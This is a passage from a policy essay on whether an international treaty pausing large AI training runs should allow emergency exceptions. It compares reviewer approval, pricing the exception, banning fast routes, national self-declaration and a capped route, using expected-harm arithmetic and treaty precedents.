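These percentages are estimates of p, the probability that the emergency is real, in the earlier comparison of expected harms. If the model has a 30 percent chance of working, one approval justifies the run only if D is less than 10 percent of the harm the model could prevent, and a second approval raises that limit to about 21 percent.

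To approve 90 percent of genuine requests, a reviewer who must answer all five questions correctly needs to be right about 98 percent of the time on each, assuming the errors are independent (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). A false request might fail on only one of the five questions, and a clever applicant would make sure it was the one with the most secret evidence.

The second review helps this much only if it is independent, meaning the two reviewers do not tend to make the same mistakes. They often would if both relied on the same intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. Other agencies could repeat the claim without adding evidence.

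Suppose the second reviewer checks half the requests independently and relies on the first reviewer's source for the other half, giving the same answer as the first reviewer. Of the requests the first reviewer approved, the second then approves an average of 8.55 of the nine genuine ones and 10.8 of the 18 false ones, so 44 percent of the requests that pass both reviews are genuine. If the second reviewer always relies on the first reviewer's source, the figure stays at 33 percent.

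The two reviewers should therefore examine different evidence. One could study the malicious software and the grid's records while the other tested existing models and checked how quickly engineers could install repairs. Choosing one American and one Chinese reviewer would also make them less likely to rely on the same source, but either might have a political reason to approve or refuse the request.

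### Making the applicant pay

A treaty can also try to reduce the number of false requests. If it deterred 80 of the 90 false applicants and none of the genuine ones, a single reviewer would approve nine genuine requests and two false ones, so about 82 percent of approvals would be genuine. Adding a second reviewer instead would result in a lower percentage.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, presents a theory of treaties with an escape clause. The clause lets a government temporarily raise tariffs it had promised to keep low if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. A government may want to do this when it comes under pressure from a struggling industry. Other governments cannot see how strong that pressure is, and the government has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

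If the treaty sets the right price for using the emergency exception, a government uses it only when the pressure is severe. Governments under less pressure do not find the exception worth the price, so nobody has to prove that their claims are false. If the price is too low, governments use the exception all the time, and if it is too high, they may abandon the treaty instead. The international body mainly has to confirm that the government has paid, which is usually much easier than judging its reasons.

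The burden of applying for urgent approval to train an AI model has to outweigh what a false applicant would gain from approval, but not what a genuine one would gain. It should also be heavier for a false applicant than for a genuine one. A fee would be a poor choice because a company that expected to earn billions from a better model could outbid a poor country in the middle of a blackout.

Giving up later computing is the simplest option. The grid's government might lose five FLOP of its ordinary training for every FLOP in the emergency run, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. This equals fifteen runs at the treaty's limit and would leave the 10,000 chips idle for about 44 days. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $21 million, which a rich state would pay.

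The amount an applicant must give up could instead depend on the size of its AI industry. If applicants had to stop all large training runs for 30 days, a country using a million chips for training would lose up to $1.4 billion worth of computing, while one using 10,000 would lose about $14 million. But even a large loss to the applicant does not make other countries safer, because canceling fifteen small runs does little to offset one dangerous model.

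Requiring applicants to share the benefits is a better way to separate real emergencies from false ones. A government that wants to restore its electricity loses little if other countries get the same repairs, but one that wants an advantage over its rivals loses much of what it hoped to gain. The treaty should require the applicant to share the repairs or supervised access to the model, but not the weights, which would be easier to steal if every member had them. Supervised access would still need limits, because a rival could use the model's answers to plan attacks or train a copy.

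Accepting inspectors is probably the most useful condition to attach to an emergency approval. For two years after the run, the applicant might have to admit them to all its large data centres, including those not used for the run. This would burden a government with something to hide much more than an honest one, though an honest government may have military secrets too. It would also give other countries some protection in return for the risk of allowing the run. Wagman argues that perfect verification between Washington and Beijing is impossible, and that a pact should make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice. Longer inspections would help with both.

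A very rich state might still accept all these terms, especially if it thought the model would put it permanently ahead. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If the United States could afford the exception more often, China would have good reason to see it as such a deal. The price could double each time the same country used the exception, but a treaty should probably also limit the number of uses.

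AI training also differs from trade in a more basic way. A tariff that a government has paid to impose does limited harm, which the government can later reverse. Charging for permission to train a model can show how much the applicant wants the model, but not whether it is safe, so reviewers would still need to confirm the containment before accepting payment.

### The case for no fast route

Some argue that a treaty should have a fast procedure for tightening the limits but none for loosening them. The best argument for this is that reviewers would have to decide with too little information and could not undo a mistake. Without a fast approval, those defending against a threat could still use models from before the pause, train them further within the limits, and ask other treaty members for help.

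A rule without exceptions is also much easier to enforce. If no run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who find a larger one know it is a violation. With an emergency route, they first have to check whether the run has a permit and is staying within its terms, and a government caught cheating could claim it had been about to apply for one. A rule without exceptions would also stop developers from spending money on lobbying for them.

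The main objection is that governments will leave or break a treaty that forbids them to defend themselves. Finke describes the precedent of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The United States left it in 2002, and President George W. Bush said that it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". A government refused permission to train a defensive AI model would say much the same.

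But the United States wanted a permanent missile defence, so a temporary exemption would probably not have kept it in the treaty. The case is evidence that states leave agreements that block a defence they badly want, but it is weaker evidence that an emergency clause would keep them in.

Treaties usually require members to give notice before they leave. In Finke's survey, the notice period is three months for the Biological Weapons Convention, six months for the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, and a year for the Paris climate agreement. Finke recommends four months for AI, which is shorter than roughly 70 percent of the periods in a study of 86 agreements. Four months would give the other members some time to respond, but it is far too long for a government in a blackout, whose 10,000 chips could complete the nine-day run thirteen times in that period. The government would be more likely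 to break the treaty than to leave it lawfully.

If a state left the treaty after being refused, it could train a model of any size without inspectors. This is the best argument for an emergency exception. Let x be the extra chance that a refusal makes the applicant leave, and L the expected harm if it does. Let e be the chance that the model works, and H the harm it could prevent. Approval then makes sense if p × e × H + x × L is greater than D. Even a run with small benefits of its own might be worth allowing if approving it kept a powerful state in the treaty.

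But reviewers should not use this formula for individual requests, because the applicant controls x. A government could get a request approved by threatening to leave, and the most powerful states would make the most convincing threats. The negotiators should consider the risk of withdrawal once, when they decide whether to have an emergency route, and the reviewers should then ignore it.

A treaty can also try to stop its members from leaving during a crisis. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country must give twelve months' notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and a pause that the United States and China refused to join would achieve very little.

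Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up, partly because states have used such clauses in controversial ways. The proposed agreement would end after five years unless its members renewed it or agreed on conditions for relaxing it. The fixed end date gives an unhappy member some reason to wait rather than withdraw, but it would not help a government in the middle of a power outage.

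### The case for national discretion

At the other extreme, a treaty could let each government decide for itself that it faces an emergency, start training at once and answer to the other members later. A government under attack has the best information about the threat and may be unable to share it without exposing its sources. It also has the strongest reason to act quickly. Few governments would let a rival decide whether they can defend themselves.

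Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a country that suffers an armed attack can use force in self-defence without asking permission, but it must immediately report what it has done to the Security Council. Using force is more dangerous than most training runs, so if governments can be trusted to start a defensive war without approval, it may seem odd to make them wait for approval to train a defensive model.

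Governments have also claimed self-defence to justify wars that were not defensive. Later review would be even weaker for AI, because inspectors may be unable to prove that the weights have been deleted. Every capable government would have the same freedom. If ten countries could train above the limit, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of declaring an emergency in a given year, the chance of at least one declaration that year would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

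Rivals might respond to the first declaration with their own, because they could not tell whether the model was only for defence. A model that finds flaws in one country's grid could plausibly threaten other countries' grids.

### The case for a narrow, capped route

The third position is to allow urgent runs, but only up to a fixed size and on terms the members have agreed in advance. Its supporters can argue that some government will eventually face an emergency bad enough to make it ignore a complete ban, and that it would be better for that government to train one model of a known size with inspectors in the building than to train in secret. Negotiators would also have time to think about the terms, which they would not have during a blackout.

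A narrow emergency route can combine several protections. The price would deter some false applicants, and separate reviewers would catch some of the rest. The cap and the containment rules would limit the damage from any that got through. None has to work perfectly, but a single failure, such as both reviewers believing a forged intelligence report, could defeat several at once.

The case is weakest if the cap has to be high. For the grid model, the members would have to allow three times the ordinary limit, and they might not know whether that was safe. If 3 × 10^24 FLOP were enough to create a catastrophic model, the inspectors' only real protection would be containing it. If that much compute were not enough, other governments would ask why the ordinary limit was so low. The members could answer that a small extra risk is acceptable once in an emergency but not for every developer every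 year, which is reasonable as long as emergencies remain rare.
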